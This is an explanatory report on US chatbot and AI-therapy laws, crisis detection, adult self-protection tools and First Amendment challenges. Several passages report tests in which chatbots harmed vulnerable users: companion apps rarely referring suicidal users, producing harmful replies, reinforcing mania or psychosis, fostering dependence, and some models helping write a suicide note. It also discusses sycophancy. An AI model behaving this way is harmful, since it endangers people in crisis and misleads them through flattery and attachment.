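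Confidential resources are another answer to the objection. A crisis line can usually help a teenager without telling her parents, and Adam's Law lets operators choose that option. The law also allows chatbots to give minors age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect. Operators could also let a teenager name an aunt, a school counsellor or another trusted adult in advance. This would help both someone in Amara's position and a teenager whose parent is asleep.

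The threshold for alerting parents could also change with age. A parent of a 13-year-old has a good case for hearing about any serious self-harm concern. A 17-year-old might reasonably expect her parents to be alerted only when her life is in immediate danger. Adam's Law treats these ages differently in its rules on parental blocking and memory limits, but its alert rule is the same for both.

In California, a minor aged 12 or over who is mature enough can consent to counselling, and the professional must involve a parent unless they decide that would be inappropriate. The professional has met the child, can ask about home and can change that decision later. A reviewer reading a few flagged messages has much less information.

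### What the laws on AI therapy prohibit

The clearest ban is Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025. It prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

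Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care, and from programming one to provide it. It also stops public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work. Utah's more permissive HB 452 lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. It gives companies some legal protection if they document their safety practices and involve licensed therapists in development.

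Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a minor's health problems, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. By November 2025, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI.

Chatbots' poor record with mental illness is a good argument for these laws. Common Sense Media found failures in how leading chatbots handled conditions including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. A therapist who makes such mistakes can lose their licence. Therapists may also notice weight loss or the smell of alcohol, which a patient might never mention to a chatbot.

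The argument is weaker where people have no alternative to a chatbot. More than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. A ban on AI therapy doesn't shorten the wait to see one, and it may push people towards less specialised products. The Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state's ban. Those users could still describe their symptoms to a general assistant that isn't presented as a therapist.

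The Illinois law may also prohibit the most promising kind of professional supervision. In a study published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. Among users with depression, depression symptoms fell by an average of about 51% over four weeks. The improvement was roughly 0.85 standard deviations greater than among people on a waiting list, a much larger effect than any in the trials of ordinary companion chatbots.

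The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, and included no minors. It also can't show how Therabot would behave unsupervised. But Illinois bars even licensed professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, so a clinic there apparently couldn't offer Therabot under supervision. The law would keep most of its protection if it made an exception for chatbots that have passed a trial and are supervised by clinicians who read flagged conversations and can reach the patient. One clinician could then look after many more people than weekly appointments allow, though someone would have to work out how many a clinician can properly supervise.

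## What can be done for adults at risk?

Operators can offer help to any adult who seems to be in crisis, and they can let adults set up stronger protection for themselves while they are well. They can't reliably restrict only the adults in danger, because even a very good detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. In 2026 tests, general assistants usually referred a suicidal user to outside help, but two popular companion apps rarely did.

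### Why the methods for minors don't carry over

An operator can check a user's age once, because an adult stays an adult, but a check for suicidal thoughts or mania would soon be out of date. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis in any week, each crisis lasts four weeks and nobody has more than one a year. About 2% of users would then have a crisis during the year, and a list of the people in crisis in January would miss nearly everyone in crisis in March.

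Parents have legal authority over minors, but nobody has that authority over most adults. A competent adult can refuse medical treatment even if the refusal is likely to be fatal. American states can generally keep people in hospital against their will only if those people are dangerous or can't meet their basic needs. A psychiatrist can't forbid a lonely patient to talk to a chatbot, so a law requiring operators to lock out overly attached adults would use software to impose a restriction that doctors can't.

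### How many people are in crisis?

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI, which published them in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

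Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is between 0.15% and 0.37% of users, or 1.2 to 3 million people a week. The figures include teenagers but leave out people who are isolated but not unusually attached to ChatGPT, and those who never mention their suicidal plans to it.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of sign, had outside experts review them, and looked for real conversations that matched. The company accepted some false positives to find enough real cases. It warned that such conversations are so rare that a small change in method can change the estimates a lot.

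OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still took its figure of more than a million users a week from the 2025 data. Definitions also differ widely. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast OpenAI's finding that 0.01% of messages show possible psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. Both figures could be right, because the first measures how many messages are about an emergency, while the second measures how many teenagers have ever used an AI companion.

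### What the crisis protocols require

New York's 2025 companion chatbot law requires operators to have a crisis protocol for users of every age. Fines for violations go to a state suicide prevention fund (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*). The fines can reach $15,000 a day, but operators don't have to report anything to the state (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

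California's SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, to report to the state every year, according to *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026). The report must include the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service. That number won't show whether anyone called, and it would be high for a chatbot that displayed a helpline whenever someone mentioned death.

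In New York, California and most other states with crisis protocols, the duties begin only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticises the New York and California laws for leaving out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. A man in a manic episode, for example, may feel wonderful and never mention suicide. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit of nine chatbots across 810 simulated conversations. The chatbots most often behaved in concerning ways with users who had mania or psychosis.

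### Do chatbots follow them?

General assistants usually respond well when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of 17 chatbots, using 2,550 scripted conversations that opened with suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply 99.7% of the time and nearly always named a specific resource.

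The scripted user then refused the help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending it after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Dropping the referral sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Suicide prevention training teaches people to ask what is stopping someone from getting help, but the chatbots asked this in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help. The chatbots that dropped the referral soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could deepen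 dependence.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and filters that a consumer app may add. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the public products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They collected 960 conversations in which software played one of six suicidal people. Crisis-referral coverage was 82.9% for four general assistants but 5.4% for Character.AI and Replika.

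The companion apps also wrote more harmful replies, and got worse when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviours per conversation to 18. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, did about as badly as the companion apps, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better.

These results don't prove that either companion app broke American law. The simulated users were Singaporean and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which may have confused models trained mainly on American or European text. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it could have favoured GPT-5.5. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 5% and 83%.

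Role play may explain some of it. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, most of them small, on 840 short statements based on depression and anxiety questionnaires. When told to play popular characters from Character.AI, most models gave referrals to any kind of professional or helpline less than half as often. Companion chatbots normally play a character. Even without one, the models that gave a helpline put it about two-thirds of the way through the reply on average, where a distressed reader could easily miss it.

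A regulator that only counted referrals would also pass some dangerous replies. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations that the nonprofit Transluce simulated. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly, but some would urge a user to seek support and then help write the suicide note.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are in crisis this week. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

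| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not in crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about one in eight. The detector is good, but people who aren't in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. For half the flags to be right, the detector could mistakenly flag only about 0.14% of people who aren't in crisis. They might include a novelist writing a death scene, a nurse asking about overdoses and a widow describing her grief.

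The detector wrongly flags 7.4 people for each one it flags correctly. Responding to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a person in crisis more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a person who isn't.

**An offer of help** is easy to justify. A novelist who doesn't need it can read two lines about a helpline and carry on, while someone in crisis may call. Most people won't, judging by research that Nepal and colleagues cite, which found that only a minority of those who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it. But the offer interrupts users so little that a small benefit is enough.

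A lockout fails because it may not help even the people in crisis. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that one model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk. They warn that such withdrawal can discourage people from seeking help or make them feel abandoned. A lockout is a complete withdrawal, and it would also cut almost 10,000 other people off from a tool that many of them use for work.

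**A call to the police** could save someone's life, but if calls were based on flags alone, officers would visit more than seven people who weren't in crisis for every one who was. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the dead had shown signs of mental illness. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. An emergency call is easier to justify when a trained person has read the conversation and the user has written, for example, that she has just taken an overdose.

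Human reviewers can't read everything the detector flags. At ten minutes each, 11,335 cases a week would occupy about 47 full-time reviewers, and a service with 800 million users would need nearly 38,000. The chatbot can narrow the list first by asking flagged users directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If 70% of those in crisis and 4% of the others said yes, 945 correct flags and 399 wrong ones would remain, so about seven in ten would be correct. The 405 people in crisis who said no would still have seen the offer of help.

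Operators also need to know how serious the danger is. A psychiatrist would offer support and a safety plan to someone who wishes not to wake up, but would want a same-day appointment with someone who has pills and has chosen a date. Krishnan and colleagues tested automated moderation tools on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels. OpenAI's tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, but put too many posts in the most severe level. A general language model given the psychiatrist's definitions did better, but still scored only 0.56 out of 1 on the four-level task. That may be good enough to choose between two kinds of helpline message, but not to decide whom to send to a user's home.

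### Protection that adults choose

Adults can sign up for protection themselves, which avoids the problem of detecting who is at risk. The simplest tool is a limit on their own use that they can loosen only after a one-day delay, as in the *Digital Addiction* trial. The delay would keep them from loosening the limit on impulse, which would matter most late at night.

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a more ambitious tool. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

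1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. As with OpenAI's alerts to parents, trained reviewers check the case first. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message without a transcript.

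When a flag is uncertain, alerting a contact the user has chosen is better than calling the police. The user has agreed to the alert, and a mistake usually leads to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. The user also gets a warning first, so someone who has been misunderstood has a chance to call the contact and explain.

The tool probably reaches few people. NPR reported that setting it up may be hard for someone in crisis, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people have set it up. If uptake matched the 1% or less that Snapchat and Discord reported for parental links, the tool would cover at most 15 of the 1,500 people in crisis in the example. The most isolated adults may also have nobody to nominate.

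Gambling offers a stricter model, self-exclusion, in which people ask casinos or betting sites to turn them away for a fixed period. Britain's GAMSTOP register covers every licensed gambling website. People who sign up are excluded for at least six months and can't cancel early.

Self-exclusion seems to help many of the people who use it. Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people in Missouri four to ten years after they had barred themselves from the state's casinos (*One Decade of Self Exclusion*, 2010). Most gambled less and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded at least once, so the researchers attributed the benefit more to enrolling than to enforcement. People also tend to enrol when their gambling is at its worst, and some would have improved anyway.

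Most gamblers who sign up for self-exclusion have serious problems. In a 2000 study by Robert Ladouceur and colleagues, 95% of 220 people who had excluded themselves from a Quebec casino were probable pathological gamblers. However, Robert Williams and colleagues estimated that only 0.6% to 7% of Canada's problem gamblers had ever signed up. Online gamblers who exclude themselves can also gamble elsewhere. In a 2020 Swedish survey by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff, 38% of the online gamblers who had used the national self-exclusion register had gambled since.

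A national self-exclusion register would work less well for chatbots than for gambling. Gambling sites already verify their customers' identities, but chatbot operators would have to start identifying every user to recognise the few on the register. People who excluded themselves from general assistants might also be unable to do their jobs.

A narrower option would let adults ask an operator to switch off the companion features for six months while keeping the rest of the service. Operators in New York will soon need a version without simulated affection or long-term personal memory for anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, so offering it to adults who ask should cost them little.

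### When may someone else decide?

The argument from autonomy is that adults may run their own lives, even badly. They know their own circumstances better than a company does, and a rule that protects one person may take away another's only companionship. The argument from impaired judgement is that some choices don't reflect what a person really wants. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill would not have let the passer-by stop someone who understood the risk, unless that person was a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think it through.

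Rob, a hypothetical 34-year-old with bipolar disorder, hasn't slept for three nights. He is using a chatbot to plan a business that will take all his savings, and he has never felt better. His impaired judgement is a strong argument for intervening, because he would probably reject the plan in a month.

Many people with bipolar disorder accept this argument for themselves. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked British people with the condition about self-binding directives, in which someone who is well asks in advance to be treated during a later episode, even if they refuse at the time. Of 565 people who gave their reasons, 82% supported the idea, mostly because their thinking changes when they are ill. People who answered the survey may be unusually interested in the subject, but their support suggests that overriding a refusal can sometimes respect a person's autonomy.

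Trusted Contact wouldn't do this for Rob, because it responds only to self-harm and he could remove his sister as his contact whenever she annoyed him. A better tool would let him ask the operator, while he is well, to contact her if he chats through two nights in a row, and to stop him from cancelling this for a week.

If this is Rob's first episode, he will have made no arrangements in advance. The case for overriding him is then weaker, because the operator is guessing. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in only 0.07% of users, so one in 17 of the example detector's flags would be correct. The chatbot can still stop praising the business plan, point out that he hasn't slept and suggest that he see a doctor before he spends anything. These responses would not harm a user who was merely excited.

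Leonard, also hypothetical, is a 78-year-old widower who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening. He knows it is software, pays his bills and says he is content. He may be lonely and grieving, but neither stops him from understanding his choice. He should be free to continue, even if his children find the arrangement sad.

A companion chatbot may keep an isolated adult from something better, such as a lunch club. The evidence on isolated users is mixed, and if someone who uses a chatbot for three hours has no club to go to, a two-hour cap would just leave him with an hour of silence. New York's Office for the Aging has been giving ElliQ, a talking companion robot, to isolated older people since 2022. It reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but that figure is based on users' own answers, with no comparison group.

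Taking a companion away can also do harm. When Replika abruptly removed erotic role play in February 2023, many users described grief, and moderators of their Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines.

Respecting Leonard's choice is compatible with protecting him from the operator. He has good reason to want a chatbot that lets him say goodnight without pleading with him to stay, and that encourages him to see other people. The operator could invite him to name a contact, as China's draft rules would require for elderly users, and accept a refusal.

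At-risk adults would need the most protection if they became suicidal. Liao and colleagues found the most harmful combination of user and chatbot they tested was an elderly widow with a suicide plan talking to a Character.AI bully persona, which averaged 33 harmful behaviours per conversation. A daily limit would have shortened those conversations, but it would not have given her anyone to call.

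## Can these restrictions survive in court?

Courts will probably uphold some of the new chatbot rules and strike down others. Rules that bar chatbots from helping minors harm themselves look fairly safe, while New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look the weakest. Time limits are in doubt because a federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour limit on social media in February 2026. Nobody appears to have sued over Adam's Law or S9051B by early December 2026, so these predictions rest on cases about other products.

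### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, so a state can't order a publisher to cut a chapter from a book. Ordering a carmaker to fit airbags raises no First Amendment question. A chatbot resembles both the book and the car because it is a commercial product that produces words.

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also allowed claims that the app's design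 was defective, for example because it lacked age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

The ruling left the main question open, and other judges don't have to follow it. No appeals court will review the ruling because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Three groups could claim a right to speech here:

- **The company** can argue that it shapes the output through training and instructions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would hold if an AI system made the choices. Nobody at Character.AI chooses or reads a particular reply before the user sees it.
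- **Adults** have a right to receive speech as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It relied on the recipients' rights, so an adult may have a right to read a chatbot's reply even if the reply has no human speaker. Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights.
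- **Minors** have weaker rights than adults, but substantial ones. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

Users' own messages are speech whether or not the chatbot's replies are, and a session limit stops a teenager from writing messages as well as from reading replies.

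### What a state has to prove

Courts use three main levels of review, and the choice often decides the case.

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the law needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates a product or ordinary business conduct | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, which the state needn't prove with evidence |
| Intermediate | The law affects speech but not because of its content, or it regulates commercial speech | An important aim, a real problem, and a measure that helps directly without restricting much more speech than necessary |
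| Strict | The law singles out speech for its content | A compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

California's rule turns off a companion chatbot's push notifications to minors by default. If a court treats this as regulation of product design, the state needs only a sensible reason for it. If the court treats it as a restriction on speech that applies regardless of the message, the state has to show that notifications cause a real problem and that turning them off helps. If California had banned only affectionate notifications, it would probably have to show that no less restrictive rule would work.

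States can also win without a court deciding that their law is constitutional. Trade groups usually bring a "facial" challenge, which asks a court to block a whole law or provision instead of one use of it. Since *Moody*, they have had to show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, rejected a challenge to Georgia's social media age checks on this ground in October 2026. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that NetChoice, the trade group that sued, hadn't even listed all the members that the law covered. The same court has let Florida enforce its social media restrictions for children, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

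### The main rulings

| Case | Court and date | Ruling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (pornography sites) | Supreme Court, June 27, 2025 | Texas can require age checks | Final |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (chatbot) | Federal trial court in Florida, May 21, 2025 | Declined to treat the output as speech at that stage | Parties agreed to settle |
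| *CCIA v. Paxton* (Texas app store law) | Federal trial court in Texas, December 23, 2025; Fifth Circuit, June 4, 2026 | The trial court blocked the law, and the appeals court lifted the block | In force; no appeal decision reported |
| NetChoice's challenge to Virginia's time limit | Federal trial court in Virginia, February 27, 2026 | Blocked the limit for now | Still blocked; no appeal decision reported since the October 28 hearing |

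Ken Paxton, named in both Texas cases, is the state's attorney general. The rulings in the last two rows are preliminary. A judge who blocks a law at this stage has decided that the challenger will probably win, not that the law is unconstitutional.

### Age checks: from pornography to conversation

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas's reasoning had four main steps:

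1. A state can keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them.
2. That power includes requiring proof of age.
3. Adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check.
4. The burden on adults is therefore incidental, so intermediate review applies, and the law passes.

The first step doesn't work for most chatbot conversations. A 15-year-old has a constitutional right to read about *Hamlet* or how to make up with a friend, though not to pornography. KAXE's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) draws a similar contrast with a Mississippi law that requires age checks on ordinary social media. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce that law during the litigation. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law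 for Now* (2025).

Some lower courts have since been more receptive to age checks on sites other than pornography sites. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about the state's social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis criticise that ruling in *Netchoice stories* and argue that the approval of age checks for pornography is spreading to other sites.

An age check for sexual role play with a chatbot would fit the Supreme Court's reasoning well, but one for a chatbot that gives compliments would need a different justification.

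### App stores: a bookshop or a shop counter?

*Protecting Minors on Mobile Devices* (Calvert, 2026) reports that supporters of the Texas app store law say it only "regulates contracts with minors". Judge Robert Pitman disagreed. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (FindLaw, 2025), he likened the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter.

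Pitman applied strict review partly because of the law's exemptions. The law required teenagers to get a parent's consent to download a newspaper's app, but not an app from an organisation that runs college entrance tests. Pitman also found that Texas had offered no evidence that most of the apps covered by the law, such as dictionary and weather apps, harmed minors. He concluded that the law would also fail intermediate review for lack of evidence.

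Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which lifted the block in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. The law therefore faced intermediate scrutiny at most, and it might not regulate speech at all. The judges thought age checks and parental consent probably protected children's data, safety and privacy.

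The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects that app stores don't deal only in commercial speech (WLF, *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton*, 2026). The objection has force, because a newspaper subscription is also a contract, yet a state could not freely control who buys newspapers. In July the Supreme Court declined to restore the block, but Cobler and Nguyen report that it gave no reasons, so the order shows little about how it would rule. At a hearing in August, the Fifth Circuit debated whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman.

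The commercial argument could help California defend its age signal, which an app receives before any conversation begins. California's system is also less burdensome than Texas's, because it requires neither proof of age nor a parent's consent. But the commercial argument does little to help defend S9051B, which regulates what a chatbot writes after the download.

### Virginia's one-hour limit

Virginia's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and a judge blocked it eight weeks later. She found that NetChoice's challenge would probably succeed on First Amendment grounds (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In one of her examples, a minor could not watch a church service longer than an hour on YouTube but could watch similar religious programming on a streaming service.

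Virginia defends its social media time limit by arguing that "social media is addictive and harmful to children" (MediaPost's *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026)). NetChoice replies that the law "dramatically restricts" minors' access to places where they speak and read (MediaPost's *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits* (2026)). In August a divided Fourth Circuit panel refused to let Virginia enforce the limit during the appeal (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026)). At the October hearing, one judge saw a "big brother atmosphere" in the law and suggested that he would keep it blocked (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

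Like Virginia's law, Adam's Law sets a default cap that a parent can lift. Its daily limit is twice as long, but it also covers 16- and 17-year-olds. California can argue that its cap restricts teenagers less, because they don't meet other people through a companion chatbot. They can still message their friends and read the news after their two hours run out.

Opponents can reply that she also uses the chatbot for homework and information, and that this time counts towards the cap. They may add that the law applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs". Pitman, citing a Supreme Court precedent, wrote that a law faces strict review if it uses the "function or purpose" of speech as a stand-in for its content. If a court thought "social needs" was such a stand-in, Adam's Law as a whole could face strict review, even though the cap covers conversations on every subject.

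### Design rules and risk assessments in California

Rules that turn off notifications and limit memory look most like product safety rules, because they apply whatever the conversation is about. California also has a helpful precedent in the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal over Adam's Law. In September 2025, that court refused to block most of SB 976, the state's law on addictive feeds. It did block a rule about displaying like counts, which it considered a content-based restriction.

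Operators' risk assessments under Adam's Law, which cover risks such as severe psychological harm, are more legally vulnerable than they look. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of California's earlier Age-Appropriate Design Code that made companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court held that the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on a contested subject and to act as its censors. California could argue that Adam's Law requires ordinary safety testing of a company's own product, whereas the earlier law concerned content that was often other people's. That distinction is reasonable, but it is weaker if a court decides that a chatbot's replies are the company's own speech.

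### Which of New York's rules are about content?

| Feature that S9051B restricts | New York's best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit output | States can keep minors from obscene material | The ban may also cover serious fiction |
| Facilitating suicide or self-harm | It prevents a grave and specific harm | "Endorsement or promotion" could include a character's words in a story |
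| Use of older personal information | It regulates data, not ideas | It blocks useful replies too |
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human | States can punish false claims about a product | A user who asks for role play isn't deceived |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | It targets the pretence of a mind, not any idea | It applies even to users who know the chatbot is software |
| Flattery and sycophancy | It protects minors from manipulation | It depends on what the chatbot writes about the user |

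Suppose a 16-year-old asks which of two arguments for lowering the voting age is better. Under S9051B, the chatbot could probably say that the first has more evidence, but not that it prefers the first. New York can argue that the teenager loses no information, only a false impression that the software has preferences. This is a fairly good defence, but the law bans opinions even when the user asks for one and knows that the chatbot is a machine.

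The flattery ban is harder to defend. A chatbot can call a student's essay dreadful, but it might break the law by calling it superb. A court could see this as favouring one opinion over another, and such restrictions are among the hardest to justify. California's narrower rule against disproportionate praise has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Vagueness is a separate objection. A law is invalid if people have to guess what it prohibits, and courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech. S9051B doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. CCIA raised this objection even against an earlier, narrower ban. The attorney general could narrow the ban by regulation, which would help with both objections.

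Adults can object too, because they have to pass an age check before they can use a chatbot with the banned features. The Supreme Court accepted a similar burden for pornography because minors had no right to it. New York can't claim that minors have no right to a chatbot that expresses opinions, but it can point out that the restricted version still lets adults discuss almost any subject.

If someone does sue, New York may lose only part of the law. Under S9051B, the remaining provisions stay in force if a court strikes one down, so the rule on suicide could survive without the one on flattery. A company that challenged the entire law would also have the problem NetChoice had in Georgia, because some of the twelve bans are probably valid. It would have a better chance if it challenged the flattery and opinion bans separately, perhaps using a homework tutor as its example.

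A pending Texas case may be an early sign of how courts will treat rules about content for minors. Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reports that in July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on a law that requires companies to filter what minors see, but that the full court has agreed to rehear the case.

NetChoice filed two suits against New York in November. One concerns the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The other concerns warning labels on social media, which NetChoice considers forced speech (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*). Neither suit is about chatbots, but the second could affect the notices that most chatbot laws require. Courts are usually more lenient towards laws that require short factual statements about a product, so requiring the notice "this is an AI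 system" should be easier to defend than requiring a warning that the product harms mental health.

### Why evidence matters

In the video game case, California cited studies linking violent games to aggression. The Supreme Court rejected them because they showed correlation rather than causation, and because the effects were small and similar to those of other media, including cartoons. Much of the research on chatbots and loneliness has the same weaknesses, and most of it concerns adults.

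The evidence supports some provisions better than others. In the British trial, warmer chatbots made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. New York would therefore have to argue that attachment itself harms minors, or find better evidence. In California, the finding that heavier ChatGPT users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did would weaken any argument that a daily cap reduces loneliness. The state has a better argument for the one-hour session limit, because tests show that chatbots' safeguards weaken in long conversations.

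Under strict review, a state must also show that milder measures wouldn't work. Pitman suggested that Texas could have encouraged voluntary filters and taught parents to use them. California could answer that fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and Discord had linked accounts. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers had asked their provider to block sexual channels, but the Court wasn't convinced that voluntary blocking was ineffective, because better publicity might have helped. California would need to show that parents ignore these tools even when they know about them.

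Gaps in a law can also make it harder to defend. A teenager who reaches her daily limit on one company's chatbot can open another's, which makes the cap look less like a serious attempt to prevent harm. Under strict review, a gap like this can be enough for a court to strike down the law. Under intermediate review, however, the Fifth Circuit noted that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop".

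Judges also differ in how much proof they require under intermediate scrutiny. Pitman looked for evidence that the Texas law would work and found none. The Fifth Circuit thought the law would likely work, but cited no trial or survey that tested it.

### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law even when the state law doesn't violate the First Amendment. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. In the order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked for a proposal for a national law that would pre-empt state AI laws.

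The order's exception for child safety appears in the part about the proposed national law, which must not seek to pre-empt otherwise lawful state protections for children. The part that sets up the task force has no such exception, so the Justice Department could still sue over Adam's Law or S9051B, though suing over a children's safety law would be politically awkward.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by unfairly burdening trade between states. New York has some protection against the trade argument, because S9051B doesn't apply when the user is physically outside the state.

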